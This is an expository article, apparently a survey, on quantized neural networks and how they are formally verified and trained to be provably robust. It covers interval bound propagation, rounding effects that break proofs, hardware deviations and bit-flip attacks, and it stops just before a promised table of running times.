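# Training quantized neural networks to satisfy formally verified safety properties

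## Quantized networks, formal verification and certified training

A quantized neural network computes with small integers in place of the 32-bit floating-point numbers common in training. Any neural network passes its input through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds constants called biases, and applies a simple non-linear function, often the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The results, called activations, feed the next layer. In a quantized network, the weights and usually the activations take only the values that a few bits can encode. The number of bits, called the bit-width, is commonly eight, while binarized networks allow only two values per weight and activation.

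Engineers quantize networks to fit them onto cheap hardware. *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that often have only hundreds of kilobytes of memory and a clock speed of 40 to 400 MHz. It reports that an 8-bit integer takes a quarter of the memory of a 32-bit float, and that a multiply-and-add operation on such integers uses about a twentieth of the energy. Some of these chips are used in medical devices, vehicles and industrial robots, where a wrong output can hurt someone and testing can cover only a sample of the possible inputs. Formal verification means proving that a property holds for every input in a stated set, or finding an input that breaks it. Such proofs are hard to obtain for a network that wasn't trained with verification in mind, so researchers have begun to build verification into the training of quantized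 networks. Their work combines two fields that developed mostly separately, the training of low-bit networks and the training of provably robust full-precision networks.

### From real numbers to integers

Quantization converts a real number to an integer by dividing it by a scale s, the step between neighbouring representable values, then rounding to the nearest whole number and clamping the result to the available range. For eight bits, that range is −128 to 127 (signed) or 0 to 255 (unsigned). Multiplying the integer by s gives an approximation of the original number. Many schemes also add an integer offset, the zero-point, so that real zero falls exactly on a representable value.

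Quantizing the real range from α to β with b bits gives a step of s = (β − α) / (2^b − 1). If the range covers every observed value, a single outlier can widen it and make the step coarser for all other values, as Abushahla and colleagues point out. A narrower range keeps the step fine but clips the outliers. Rounding changes an unclipped weight by at most half a step, a bound that Xu and Singh (2025) use in training in *Compression Aware Certified Training*.

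A whole layer has more to do than round its weights. In the formulation of Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2022), in *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks*, a neuron with integer inputs x_j, integer weights w_j and integer bias b computes

y = σ( min{ 2^N − 1, ⌊M · (Σ w_j x_j + b)⌋ } )

The sum is an integer, usually too large for the bit-width of the next layer. The factor M, typically a power of two such as 1/4, scales it down, and the floor rounds the result down to an integer. The minimum then caps it at the largest N-bit value. σ is the activation function.

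A ReLU neuron with weights 0.62 and −0.37, bias 0.05, and inputs 0.83 and 0.26 outputs 0.468 in real arithmetic. A four-bit version stores the weights as signed integers (−8 to 7) and the inputs as unsigned integers (0 to 15), both with a step of 0.1. The weights become 6 and −4, and the inputs become 8 and 3. The product of a weight and an input is in units of 0.01, so the bias becomes 5 and the sum is 6·8 − 4·3 + 5 = 41. Multiplying by M = 1/4 gives 10.25, which the floor rounds down to 10. Each output step is worth 0.04, so the integer output represents 0.40 instead of 0.468. Larger inputs can also trigger the clamp. Inputs of 1.5 and 0 become 15 and 0, which give a sum of 95 and a scaled value of 23 after rounding down. The clamp reduces this to 15, which represents 0.60, while the real neuron would output 0.98.

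### Training through the rounding

The simplest way to obtain a quantized network is to train it in floating point and then convert it to integers, with scales chosen to keep the integer network close to the original. This is called post-training quantization. It usually reduces accuracy, by an amount that depends on the dataset and the architecture. Quantization-aware training instead simulates the integer network's rounding in every forward pass, so that training can find weights that perform well after rounding.

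Rounding the weights makes it difficult to train with gradients. Training adjusts each weight according to the slope of the loss, which measures how wrong the network's output is. In the example above, raising the first weight from 0.62 to 0.64 changes nothing, because both values give the integer weight 6. At 0.66 the integer weight becomes 7 and the output jumps from 0.40 to 0.48. The output is a step function of the weight. Because its slope is zero between jumps and undefined at them, gradient descent never changes the weight.

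The most common remedy, according to Lechner and colleagues, is the straight-through estimator. It applies the rounding in the forward pass but treats it as the identity (output equals input) when computing gradients in the backward pass. Suppose the neuron's target output is 0.60 and the loss is the squared error. The slope of the loss with respect to the output is 2·(0.40 − 0.60) = −0.4. Without rounding, the slope of the output with respect to the first weight would be the input, 0.8. The estimator multiplies the two slopes to get −0.32, and a step size of 0.1 moves the stored weight from 0.62 to 0.652. On the next forward pass that weight rounds to 7, and the output rises to 0.48. Training keeps a full-precision copy of each weight so that updates can accumulate, since many are too small to reach the next integer alone.

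The number −0.32 is a useful guess about direction, but it is not the slope of any function the integer network computes. This does not undermine a safety proof, because the proof depends only on the finished integer weights, not on how training found them. Other schemes round randomly to one of the two nearest values, or learn the largest representable value along with the weights.

### What a verifier decides

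Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the verification problem in its usual form. Given a network f, a set X of inputs and a property ψ of the output, decide whether

for all x in X, ψ(f(x)) holds.

In practice a verifier searches for a counterexample, an x in X whose output violates ψ. If none exists, the property is proved.

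Local robustness is by far the most studied property. For this property, X contains every input within distance ε of a given input, and ψ requires the predicted class to stay the same. Distance usually means the largest change to any single coordinate (the ℓ∞ norm), so each pixel of an image may shift by up to ε independently of the others. ε is expressed as a fraction of the pixel range, so 2/255 allows a shift of up to two brightness levels. Checking every input individually is infeasible even at smaller radii. A grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, each free to move by one level up or down, has 3^784 variants, which is more than 10^374.

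For controller properties, X is a region of physical states that is not defined around a single reference input and can be a large part of the space in which the controller operates. A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. A rule for such a network might require the score for "no manoeuvre needed" to stay below a fixed threshold whenever another aircraft is within a certain distance and closing. Both controller properties and robustness fit the linear form c·z + d ≤ 0 adopted in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018), where z is the vector of output scores. Robustness needs one inequality for each wrong class, requiring that its score not exceed that of the right class.

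A verifier is sound if it never accepts a false property, and complete if it always finds either a proof or a counterexample. Fast methods are typically sound but incomplete. They compute a region that contains all possible outputs but is somewhat too big. If the whole region satisfies the property, so does the network; otherwise the result is "unknown". Complete verification is slow because verifying robustness is NP-complete for ReLU networks, and all known complete methods take exponential time in the worst case. The usual complete procedure is branch and bound. It computes bounds with a fast method and, where they are too loose, splits the problem into cases, for instance by whether a particular ReLU's input is negative. Within each case that ReLU is linear, so the bounds tighten. The procedure repeats until every case is settled or time runs out.

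Verifiers do run out of time. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) ran α,β-CROWN, the winner of the annual verification competition from 2021 to 2024, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per input. Checking the networks selected for one training method on one benchmark still took up to 1,585 hours in total.

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test inputs that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved local robustness. Inputs that the verifier cannot decide count as failures, so certified accuracy is a lower bound on the network's true robust accuracy. The share of inputs on which attacks fail is an upper bound. Kaulen and colleagues retrained one published configuration on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and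 measured a clean accuracy of 80.04% at ε = 2/255. An incomplete verifier proved robustness for 50.09% of the test images, while attacks failed on 68.76%. Complete verification of the original network gave 63.24%, so most of the gap between the two bounds came from the looseness of the incomplete verifier rather than from a lack of robustness.

### Training on interval bounds

Training for robustness replaces the ordinary loss by the worst loss within reach of an attacker. With θ for the weights, L for the loss and B_ε(x) for the inputs within ε of x, the objective is

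minimise over θ the average of max { L(f_θ(x′), y) : x′ in B_ε(x) }

where the average runs over training examples x with labels y. The inner maximum is as hard to compute exactly as the verification problem itself, so every method approximates it.

Adversarial training approximates the maximum loss over B_ε(x) from below. For each example, it searches for a damaging input by projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a step that increases the loss and moves back inside B_ε(x) if the step has left it. It then trains on the input it has found. The loss at that input may be lower than the true maximum, so adversarial training alone cannot prove that a network is robust. Gowal and colleagues give the example of an image of an "eight" with ε = 0.1. They ran PGD for 200 steps from each of 10 random starting points, and the network still classified the image correctly under the worst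 perturbation found. Exhaustive search found another perturbation, within the same ε, that made the network classify the image as a "two".

Training a network adversarially and then running a complete verifier on it also mostly fails to prove robustness, even though the network may well be robust. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, notes that verifiers cannot certify such networks in reasonable time, despite sustained progress in the algorithms.

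Certified training approximates the maximum from above. If an upper bound on the worst loss is small, the worst loss is small too. Most current methods obtain the bound by interval bound propagation (IBP), which Gowal and colleagues turned into a practical training method in 2018, building on earlier work with similar bounds. IBP describes the possible inputs to a layer as a box with centre μ and radius r, one entry of each per coordinate. For a linear layer with weight matrix W and bias b, the output box has

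centre μ′ = Wμ + b and radius r′ = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. The lower bounds are μ′ − r′ and the upper bounds μ′ + r′. For a ReLU, or any other increasing function, it is enough to apply the function to both ends of each interval. Doing this layer by layer costs about as much as two ordinary forward passes.

IBP's boxes are sound but often much too large. In a small example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs x₁ and x₂ each lie in [−1, 1], so the centre is (0, 0) and the radius is (1, 1). A first layer computes their sum and their difference. Each row of |W| adds up to 2, so both results lie in [−2, 2]. A second layer adds the two results, and the formula gives [−4, 4]. But the sum of x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ is 2x₁, which always lies in [−2, 2]. IBP does not account for both numbers depending on the same inputs, and this error compounds with depth. Müller,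 Eckert and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Training*, measured how much the radius grows in each layer and found factors between 10 and 100 for most linear and convolutional layers.

To train on these bounds, IBP builds the most pessimistic set of output scores, with the right class at its lower bound o_y and every other class i at its upper bound ō_i. The IBP loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of these scores:

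L_IBP = ln( 1 + Σ exp(ō_i − o_y) ), summed over all i ≠ y

Suppose the right class has a score in [2, 4] and the only wrong class has a score in [1, 3]. The loss is 0.31 at the centres, 3 and 2, and 1.31 at the pessimistic ends, 2 and 3. Minimising L_IBP pushes the network towards provable robustness, because whenever L_IBP falls below ln 2 (about 0.69), every wrong class has an upper bound below the right class's lower bound, which proves that the network is robust at that example.

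Gowal and colleagues also avoid some looseness at the output by bounding the difference between two scores instead of each score separately. If a hidden value h lies in [0, 1] and the scores are h + 0.5 and h, their separate intervals, [0.5, 1.5] and [0, 1], overlap, although the first score is always 0.5 higher.

IBP training is unstable if it uses full-sized boxes from the first step, because the bounds of an untrained network are enormous. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with ε = 0, where L_IBP equals the ordinary loss, and raise ε slowly to its target. They also minimise κ·L + (1 − κ)·L_IBP, where L is the ordinary loss on the clean input, and lower κ from 1 to 1/2 during training. Under this schedule the weights change so that the simple bounds become reasonably tight. The main finding of the 2018 work is that IBP, though a poor verifier for an arbitrary network, is a decent one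 for a network trained with it. Later work dropped the κ schedule, but Kaulen and colleagues got better results with it, which suggests that dropping it was a mistake.

Bounds that track how each output depends on the inputs are tighter, but training with them generally gives worse results than training with looser bounds. The accepted explanation is that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and so harder to minimise.

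### Small boxes, and the methods in use now

Training on full-sized boxes lowers clean accuracy. To keep r′ = |W| r small, training has to keep the weights small, even where the true worst case would do no harm. Müller and colleagues proposed SABR (Small Adversarial Bounding Regions) to loosen this constraint on the weights. SABR first runs PGD to find a damaging input within ε of the example. It then chooses a much smaller radius τ = λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and shifts the damaging input just far enough that a box of radius τ around it fits inside the original region. The IBP loss is computed on that small box only. With ε at 8 brightness levels and λ = 0.1, if the attack pushes a pixel from 100 to 108, the box for that pixel is centred at 107.2 and runs from 106.4 to 108. As λ shrinks towards 0, the method approaches adversarial training, and at λ = 1 it is ordinary IBP training. Shrinking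 the box can reduce the looseness of the bounds more than proportionally. Müller and colleagues prove that when most inputs to a ReLU layer are negative, as they observed in trained networks, the average output radius grows faster than the input radius.

The SABR loss is not a sound bound for the whole region, since the true worst case may lie outside the small box. The final guarantee does not depend on this loss, because a separate sound verifier checks the trained network over the full radius ε, and only its proofs count towards certified accuracy. The drawback is that the fast bounds used in training no longer suffice for certification, and SABR networks need branch and bound to reach their full certified accuracy.

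MTL-IBP (2024) reaches a similar compromise more simply, by minimising α·L_IBP + (1 − α)·L_adv, where L_adv is the adversarial loss. SABR and MTL-IBP are the strongest methods for full-precision networks. Plain IBP and CROWN-IBP date from 2018 to 2020 and remain common baselines. CROWN-IBP is a variant of IBP that uses tighter bounds on the final output early in training. Kaulen and colleagues tuned all four methods with the same automated search and published two configurations of each for comparison with earlier results. For each method, the table shows the configuration with the higher certified accuracy. Results are given as clean / certified accuracy in per cent. Tiny ImageNet is a harder image dataset.

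| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 69.18 / 55.99 | 50.98 / 35.35 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 76.33 / 60.94 | 52.47 / 34.41 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 80.15 / 64.44 | 54.93 / 34.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.18 / 35.27 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The newer methods are clearly ahead at the small radii. At 8/255 they gain some clean accuracy but no certified accuracy, and plain IBP has a slightly higher certified accuracy than any of them. Gowal and colleagues reported a verified error of 67.96% at that radius in 2018, which is a certified accuracy of about 32%. Certified accuracy has risen by roughly three points in the eight years since.

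Even these figures somewhat overstate the methods' performance, because Kaulen and colleagues tuned their settings on the test set, as seems to be common practice in the field. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 search on separate validation data, the results at 2/255 were worse for every method. Uneven tuning had already distorted comparisons between methods. *CTBENCH* (2024), a library and benchmark, gave each algorithm the same careful tuning and showed that much of the claimed advantage of recent algorithms over old baselines disappeared.

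That history is a reason for some caution about the newest proposals, which train a certified network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher. De Palma matches the internal activations of the two networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) matches their output probabilities instead, keeps a separate IBP term for the proof, and reports up to 5.40 percentage points more certified accuracy than matching activations. Both papers claim to improve on the state of the art, but Kaulen and colleagues included neither method in their comparison.

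## Why a proof about the full-precision network does not cover the quantized one

Most neural-network verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers. The quantized network computes a slightly different function because it rounds after every layer. The two functions usually predict the same class, but a proof covers every input in a region. If the quantized network violates the property on even one of those inputs, the proven claim is false for that network.

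Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2020), in *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, measured how often this happens. They built a complete verifier for the integer network and compared its results with those of Reluplex, a complete verifier for real-valued ReLU networks. Some properties held only for the real-valued network, and others held only after quantization.

### How rounding flips a decision

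A tiny network from the same work shows how this can happen. It has one input and two classes, A and B. The score of B is the input. The score of A is a constant, which the network computes by starting from 1/2, multiplying by 3/2, subtracting the result from 1, multiplying by 3/2 again, and then multiplying by 8. Every weight is a multiple of 1/2, so one fractional bit stores the weights exactly. Only the intermediate results need rounding, and the network rounds them down.

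| Step | Real numbers, or 3 fractional bits | 2 fractional bits | 1 fractional bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Subtract from 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 3/2 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Multiply by 8 (score of A) | 3 | 2 | 4 |

The input 3/2 belongs to class A, and an attacker can shift it by up to 1, so the score of B lies between 1/2 and 5/2. The real-valued network is robust because its score for A is 3, which is always higher. The versions with one and three fractional bits are also robust. With two fractional bits, however, A scores only 2, and the network assigns the input 5/2 to class B. A robustness proof for the real-valued network therefore does not hold for the two-bit version, and neither does a proof for the one-bit or three-bit version.

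The reverse happens at the input 9/2, which belongs to class B, with shifts of up to 2. B scores at least 5/2 under these shifts, so the version with two fractional bits is the only robust one. Counterexamples don't reliably carry over between versions either. The version with one fractional bit misclassifies the input 7/2, where it gives A a score of 4, but the version with three does not.

Rounding to the nearest value doesn't remove the problem. The number 5/16 becomes 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three (rounding ties up), so the rounded value falls and then rises again as bits are added. The example is artificial, because its last weight amplifies a rounding error of 1/8 to 1 and Giacobbe and colleagues chose the decision boundary to fall in the resulting gap. Experiments are needed to show how often trained networks behave like this.

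### Handwritten digits at six to ten bits

Giacobbe and colleagues verify an integer network by writing the question as one formula for an SMT solver. The formula requires an input inside the region, neuron values that follow the integer arithmetic exactly, and an output that violates the property. Any solution is therefore a counterexample. The variables are bit-vectors, which are fixed-length strings of bits, and the formula uses the hardware's additions, multiplications and shifts, so it accounts for every rounding. Solving it often takes hours for a single image.

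Their main test was a classifier for MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network had 890 neurons, including the inputs. They trained it in floating point, then converted it to between six and ten bits, keeping the inputs at eight bits. They then checked local robustness on 300 test images, with shifts of one brightness level for the first 200 and two for the rest. For 56 images, at least one check ran out of time, so the table gives percentages of the remaining 244.

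| Network | Classified correctly | Robust | Robust in real arithmetic, vulnerable when quantized | Vulnerable in real arithmetic, robust when quantized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bits | 73.4 | 69.7 | 25.0 | 3.3 |
| 7 bits | 91.8 | 86.5 | 6.6 | 1.6 |
| 8 bits | 92.2 | 88.9 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 9 bits | 94.3 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 10 bits | 95.5 | 91.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Real-valued | 94.7 | 91.4 | – | – |

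Most of the 25% at six bits is an ordinary loss of accuracy. In the 2019 preprint of the study by Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, an image only counts as robust if the network also classifies it correctly. That 25% corresponds to 61 images for which the real-valued proof fails at six bits. An attacker can change the six-bit network's answer on only 9 of the images it classifies correctly. The six-bit network must therefore misclassify at least 52 of the 61 without any attack, which a plain accuracy test would have revealed.

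The results at nine and ten bits are a better argument for verifying the integer network. There the quantized network is as accurate as the original, but the real-valued proof still did not hold for the quantized network on one of the 244 images. For one other image, Reluplex found an attack although the quantized network was robust. Such failures are rare, but a proof is meant to exclude rare cases. The true rate may also differ, since the 56 images that dropped out were presumably harder.

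In this network, the share of robust images rises steadily with the number of bits, from 69.7% at six bits to a plateau of 91.4% at nine. Individual images don't always follow this trend, and some were robust at seven bits but vulnerable at nine and ten. The preprint shows an altered image of a "zero" that the seven-bit and nine-bit networks classified as a "five", while the eight-bit and floating-point networks classified it correctly. A guarantee for a particular set of inputs therefore requires verifying the network at the exact bit-width that will run on the device. Accuracy is also a poor guide to choosing the bit-width, because seven bits were enough for an accuracy above 90%, but it took nine to bring the robust share above 90%.

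Attacks did not always transfer, even where both networks were vulnerable. At six bits, 1 of the 13 attacks that Reluplex found failed on the quantized network, and at ten bits 4 of 20 did. Giacobbe and colleagues took the increase as a sign that attacks on a more precise network must be more exact, though the counts seem too small to support this. They also tried a gradient-based attack designed for quantized networks. It found every vulnerable image at ten bits but missed about 4 of 33 at seven bits, so attacking the integer network directly does not replace verifying it.

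The preprint includes another digit classifier, a convolutional network with 2,238 neurons and quantization-aware training at six bits. Its test accuracy was 98.47%, against 98.56% in floating point. The first network's accuracy had dropped from 94.67% to 77.39% at the same bit-width. The two networks differ in both architecture and training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either. Of 393 correctly classified images, the solver found attacks on 5, timed out on 36, and produced proofs for the other 352. Reluplex failed on the real-valued version because of numerical instability, so it is unknown how many of those proofs would also hold for that version.

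### A controller and a grade predictor

The second test problem, which Giacobbe and colleagues left out of the published version, used a 53-neuron controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. They trained it by reinforcement learning with simulated eight-bit rounding, then converted it to six, seven, nine and ten bits. In simulation, the versions with eight or more bits all reached the top score of 1,000, while the seven-bit version scored 67.8 and the six-bit version 17.5.

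Here the verifier had to prove that the outputs of two versions of the controller differ by at most some tolerance for every state in a given box. A binary search found the smallest tolerance that holds, in steps of 0.1. For starting positions with the cart in the centre, the eight-bit controller differed from the six-bit one by up to 1.1, from the seven-bit one by up to 0.9, and from the nine-bit and ten-bit ones by up to 0.1. Even adding bits to a finished network changes its outputs, because the intermediate results round differently. A difference of 0.1 did no visible damage in simulation, but a proof that one version keeps the pole upright would not automatically cover another. The study did not attempt such a proof for any version. On a larger box, drawn from simulated runs, the comparison of the eight-bit and ten-bit controllers gave no result within 24 hours.

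The third network used attributes such as gender and the parents' education to predict students' mathematics scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The fairness property required that predictions for two students who differ only in gender be at most β points apart. Its region contains all pairs of such students, so the formula includes two copies of the network. Giacobbe and colleagues raised β until no counterexample remained, which gives the largest gap the network can produce between two such students.

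| Bits | Mean error on test data (points) | Largest gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.46 | 22 |
| 7 | 4.14 | 17 |
| 8 | 4.37 | 16 |
| 9 | 4.38 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.59 | 15 |

The test error barely changes as precision drops from ten bits to six, while the worst-case gap grows by almost half. A proof that the ten-bit network's gap never exceeds 15 points would not hold at eight bits, and the test error would not reveal this. At seven bits, the preprint reports a gap of 21 points and the published version reports 17. The preprint's network was trained for eight-bit rounding and the published one for seven-bit, which may explain the difference, but each version used only one network, so it could also be chance.

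### Floating-point code has the same gap

Even the full-precision network differs from the one in the proof when it runs on a real computer, because floating-point arithmetic rounds after every operation. Most verifiers also use floating point. Giacobbe and colleagues note that their comparison with Reluplex ignores rounding errors in both the network and the verifier.

Rounding can break properties that look too basic to check. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the example of SoftSign, an activation function that computes x / (|x| + 1). In real arithmetic it never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit floating point, SoftSign of 15 is 0.9375, while SoftSign of about 15.000003 is 0.93749994, which is lower. Adding 1 in the denominator takes the sum past 16, where neighbouring floating-point numbers are twice as far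 apart, so the sum rounds up and the quotient comes out too small. Interval bound propagation evaluates SoftSign only at the two ends of an interval, so for the interval between these two inputs, its lower bound would be higher than its upper bound.

The order of operations also affects the result, since (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. Fast convolution algorithms reorder the arithmetic heavily. Manino and colleagues, citing earlier experiments, write that the resulting deviations are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that verifiers produce.

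Tools that check C code for bugs can be used to verify the program instead of the mathematical network, but existing ones are unreliable on neural-network code. Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 pieces of such code, from single activation functions to whole networks, for which they knew the right answers. On average the tools were right on 11% of the problems and wrong on 3%, so roughly one in five of their verdicts was false. They couldn't reliably handle more than a single layer, and giving them explicit code for mathematical functions such as tanh hardly helped.

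### Integer networks on different hardware

Integer arithmetic should be safer in this respect, because the sum of a list of integers does not depend on the order of addition as long as nothing overflows. A precise description of an integer network therefore fixes its output exactly, which is not guaranteed for a floating-point network. In *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme ran fixed models on fixed inputs on 75 platforms and got inconsistent results. They trace most of the deviations to parallel instructions on CPUs and to the choice of convolution algorithm on GPUs. The differences are harmless for most inputs, but two Intel chips label one image close to the decision boundary "Shirt", with a confidence of 0.50000011, while an AMD chip labels it "Coat".

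Integer networks can also give different results on different devices. Android phones have used drivers to run networks on their accelerator chips, and the official documentation, *Neural Networks API drivers*, lists the precision that a driver must achieve in testing. A quantized result may be off by one, or by three for a test network called mobilenet_quantized. In an older version of the page, Android called the off-by-one rule "ad-hoc" and said it hoped to find more rigorous requirements. A blog post, *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network API?* (2021), explains that a chip's software may recompute the scales or shift the range slightly, for instance to represent zero exactly, and that small errors add up over the layers. The post suggests that drivers could be made exact if they ran somewhat slower. It also says that Android relaxed the tests after chip makers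 objected, but gives no source.

An error of one unit can invalidate a proof. In the small network with classes A and B, the version with three fractional bits stores A's last intermediate value, 3/8, as the integer 3. If a driver returns 2 instead, A's score drops from 3 to 2 and the input 5/2 switches to class B, although the network as specified is provably robust there. A proof could allow for this error by widening every interval by one unit at each end after each layer, but this loosens the bounds. The proof would still hold only for drivers whose error in each layer never exceeds one unit, and passing a finite set of tests does not guarantee that.

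Android has since deprecated this interface, in version 15, according to its *NNAPI Migration Guide*. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, which covers the company's current software for running small models, still accepts that some hardware will not match it bit for bit and does not offer "any hard guarantees". Even two programs on the same computer may produce different outputs from the same eight-bit model and input, as a user describes in a GitHub bug report, *Running the same model in TF and TFLiteMicro produces different outputs*. This is only one report, and a set-up mistake may have caused the difference. Still, a proof about an integer network needs a device whose arithmetic matches the formula, and the safest way to establish that is to check the code and the chip that will be used.

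### Weights that change after the proof

The stored weights can also change after verification. In an attack known as Rowhammer, repeatedly reading one row of a memory chip leaks charge into neighbouring rows and can flip bits there. In *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) give the example of an eight-bit weight of 85, or 01010101 in binary, which becomes −43 when the first bit, the sign bit, is flipped. Quantization limits the damage but does not rule it out. Networks with floating-point weights are far more exposed, because a flip in the exponent can multiply a weight enormously.

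Zhang and colleagues therefore verify the stronger property that the network stays robust on a given region of inputs even if an attacker flips up to a fixed number of bits in a fixed number of parameters. By default, they assume the attacker can alter only one parameter, because flipping several chosen bits is very difficult in practice. The direct approach is to verify every possible corrupted network separately, but an eight-bit version of the 890-neuron digit classifier has 52,650 weights and biases, so even a single bit flip would require checking 421,200 networks.

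The tool BFAVerifier replaces the attacked weight with an interval containing all its possible corrupted values and computes output bounds that hold for all of them. This interval can also include many values that no bit flip can produce. For example, a single flip turns 85 into −43, 21, 69, 81, 84, 87, 93 or 117, but the interval covers everything from −43 to 117. The tool therefore splits wide intervals into smaller ones. If the bounds still fail to prove the property, it encodes the question as an exact optimisation problem with integer and real variables and runs a standard solver on it.

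In tests on digit classifiers and ACAS Xu networks with 30 to 5,120 hidden neurons, the bounding step was up to 30 times faster than checking the corrupted networks one by one. The tool proved most of the networks safe from the bit flips considered. The results do not directly apply to a network that runs entirely on integers, because Zhang and colleagues quantize only the parameters and assume that the device converts them back and computes in floating point.

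### Checking the verifier's answer

Verifiers are large programs, and the tests on C code showed that they can be wrong. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a result that none exists is harder to trust. One solution is for the solver to output a proof certificate, a list of steps that a much smaller program can check one at a time. The result then depends on the correctness of the small checker rather than the solver.

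Binarized networks lend themselves to this because their neurons essentially count. Suppose that one neuron switches on when at least two of the inputs x₁, x₂ and x₃ are 1, that another switches on when at least two of them are 0, and that a counterexample needs both neurons on. It would have to satisfy

x₁ + x₂ + x₃ ≥ 2 and (1 − x₁) + (1 − x₂) + (1 − x₃) ≥ 2

Adding the two inequalities gives 3 ≥ 4, which is impossible, so no counterexample exists. The solver may have searched for a long time to find this combination, but the certificate only has to name the two inequalities, and the checker only has to add them. This check confirms that the formula has no solution. Whether the formula matches the device's arithmetic still needs a separate check.

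## What it costs to verify a quantized network exactly

Only a proof about the integer network applies to the device, but exact verifiers are too slow to run throughout training to find counterexamples and correct the weights. Training changes the weights thousands of times, and every change invalidates the earlier proofs. Verifying one image takes from seconds to hours, even on networks with fewer than a thousand neurons, in large part because of the rounding and clamping inside each neuron.

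### One neuron as a bit-vector formula

The four-bit neuron from the first section, with weights 6 and −4, bias 5 and scaling factor 1/4, is small enough to write out in full. For an SMT solver that works on bit-vectors, the inputs x₁ and x₂ are strings of four bits, and the formula is

s = 6·x₁ − 4·x₂ + 5
t = s shifted right by two bits
y = 0 if t < 0, 15 if t > 15, and t otherwise

The shift drops the last two bits of s, which divides s by 4 and rounds down. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, pass such formulas to the solver Boolector. Boolector first runs a quick local search for a counterexample. If that fails, it translates the formula into logic gates, with a Boolean variable for each bit, and runs a SAT solver on the result. Longer bit-vectors therefore take longer to check. Giacobbe and colleagues found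 that leaving out the last bit of every variable halved the running time on average.

Henzinger and colleagues shorten the formula by computing intervals first. Suppose the input region allows x₁ from 7 to 9 and x₂ from 2 to 4. Then s lies between 31 and 51, and t between 7 and 12. Neither end of the clamp can take effect, so the last line becomes y = t. The sum now needs 7 bits instead of the 10 that the older encoding would reserve. They also reuse multiplications. If an input feeds two neurons with weights 3 and 6, the second product is the first shifted left by one bit.

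### The same neuron as an integer program

An integer linear program consists of linear inequalities over variables that must be whole numbers. Rounding down fits this form:

4t ≤ 6x₁ − 4x₂ + 5 ≤ 4t + 3

For the inputs 15 and 0 the middle term is 95, and t = 23 is the only integer that satisfies both inequalities. The upper clamp, y = min(t, 15), needs a variable b that is 0 or 1 and a very large constant K:

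y ≤ t, y ≤ 15, y ≥ t − K·b, y ≥ 15 − K·(1 − b)

The inequalities force y = t when b = 0 and y = 15 when b = 1. The lower clamp needs another variable like b. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, use this kind of encoding for networks quantized with PyTorch. PyTorch rounds to the nearest integer and scales by an arbitrary real number, which a bit shift cannot reproduce. Earlier verifiers handled only simpler schemes.

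The older integer program in *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lists every possible output instead. It has one 0-or-1 variable per output value, exactly one of which must be 1, so a six-bit neuron needs 64 variables. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) reduces the number to its logarithm, which would be six for the same neuron. But fewer variables do not guarantee a faster search, because the number of possible outputs stays the same.

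Once a verifier has chosen one of the two linear pieces for every real-valued ReLU, a linear program settles the case quickly. Over the input region above, the real-valued version of the example neuron is always positive, so the verifier doesn't need to split it into cases. The integer version still has six possible outputs, 7 to 12. A layer of 64 such integer neurons has up to 6^64 (about 10^50) combinations of outputs, compared with at most 2^64 (about 10^19) combinations of linear pieces for 64 real-valued ReLUs.

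Solvers rule out most combinations without checking each one, but rounding makes this harder. An integer-programming solver usually begins by dropping the requirement that variables be whole numbers. For the inputs 8 and 3, t may then lie anywhere from 9.5 to 10.25, although the true value is 10. All the inputs to the next layer carry this slack, and the solver has to split on the values of individual integers to remove it.

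### Running times

Henzinger and colleagues tested a six-bit network with layers of 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, the same sizes as the 890-neuron digit classifier that Giacobbe and colleagues used. Using the same SAT solver, they compared the older encoding with their own on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images. The table gives the percentage of checked images that the solver decided either way.

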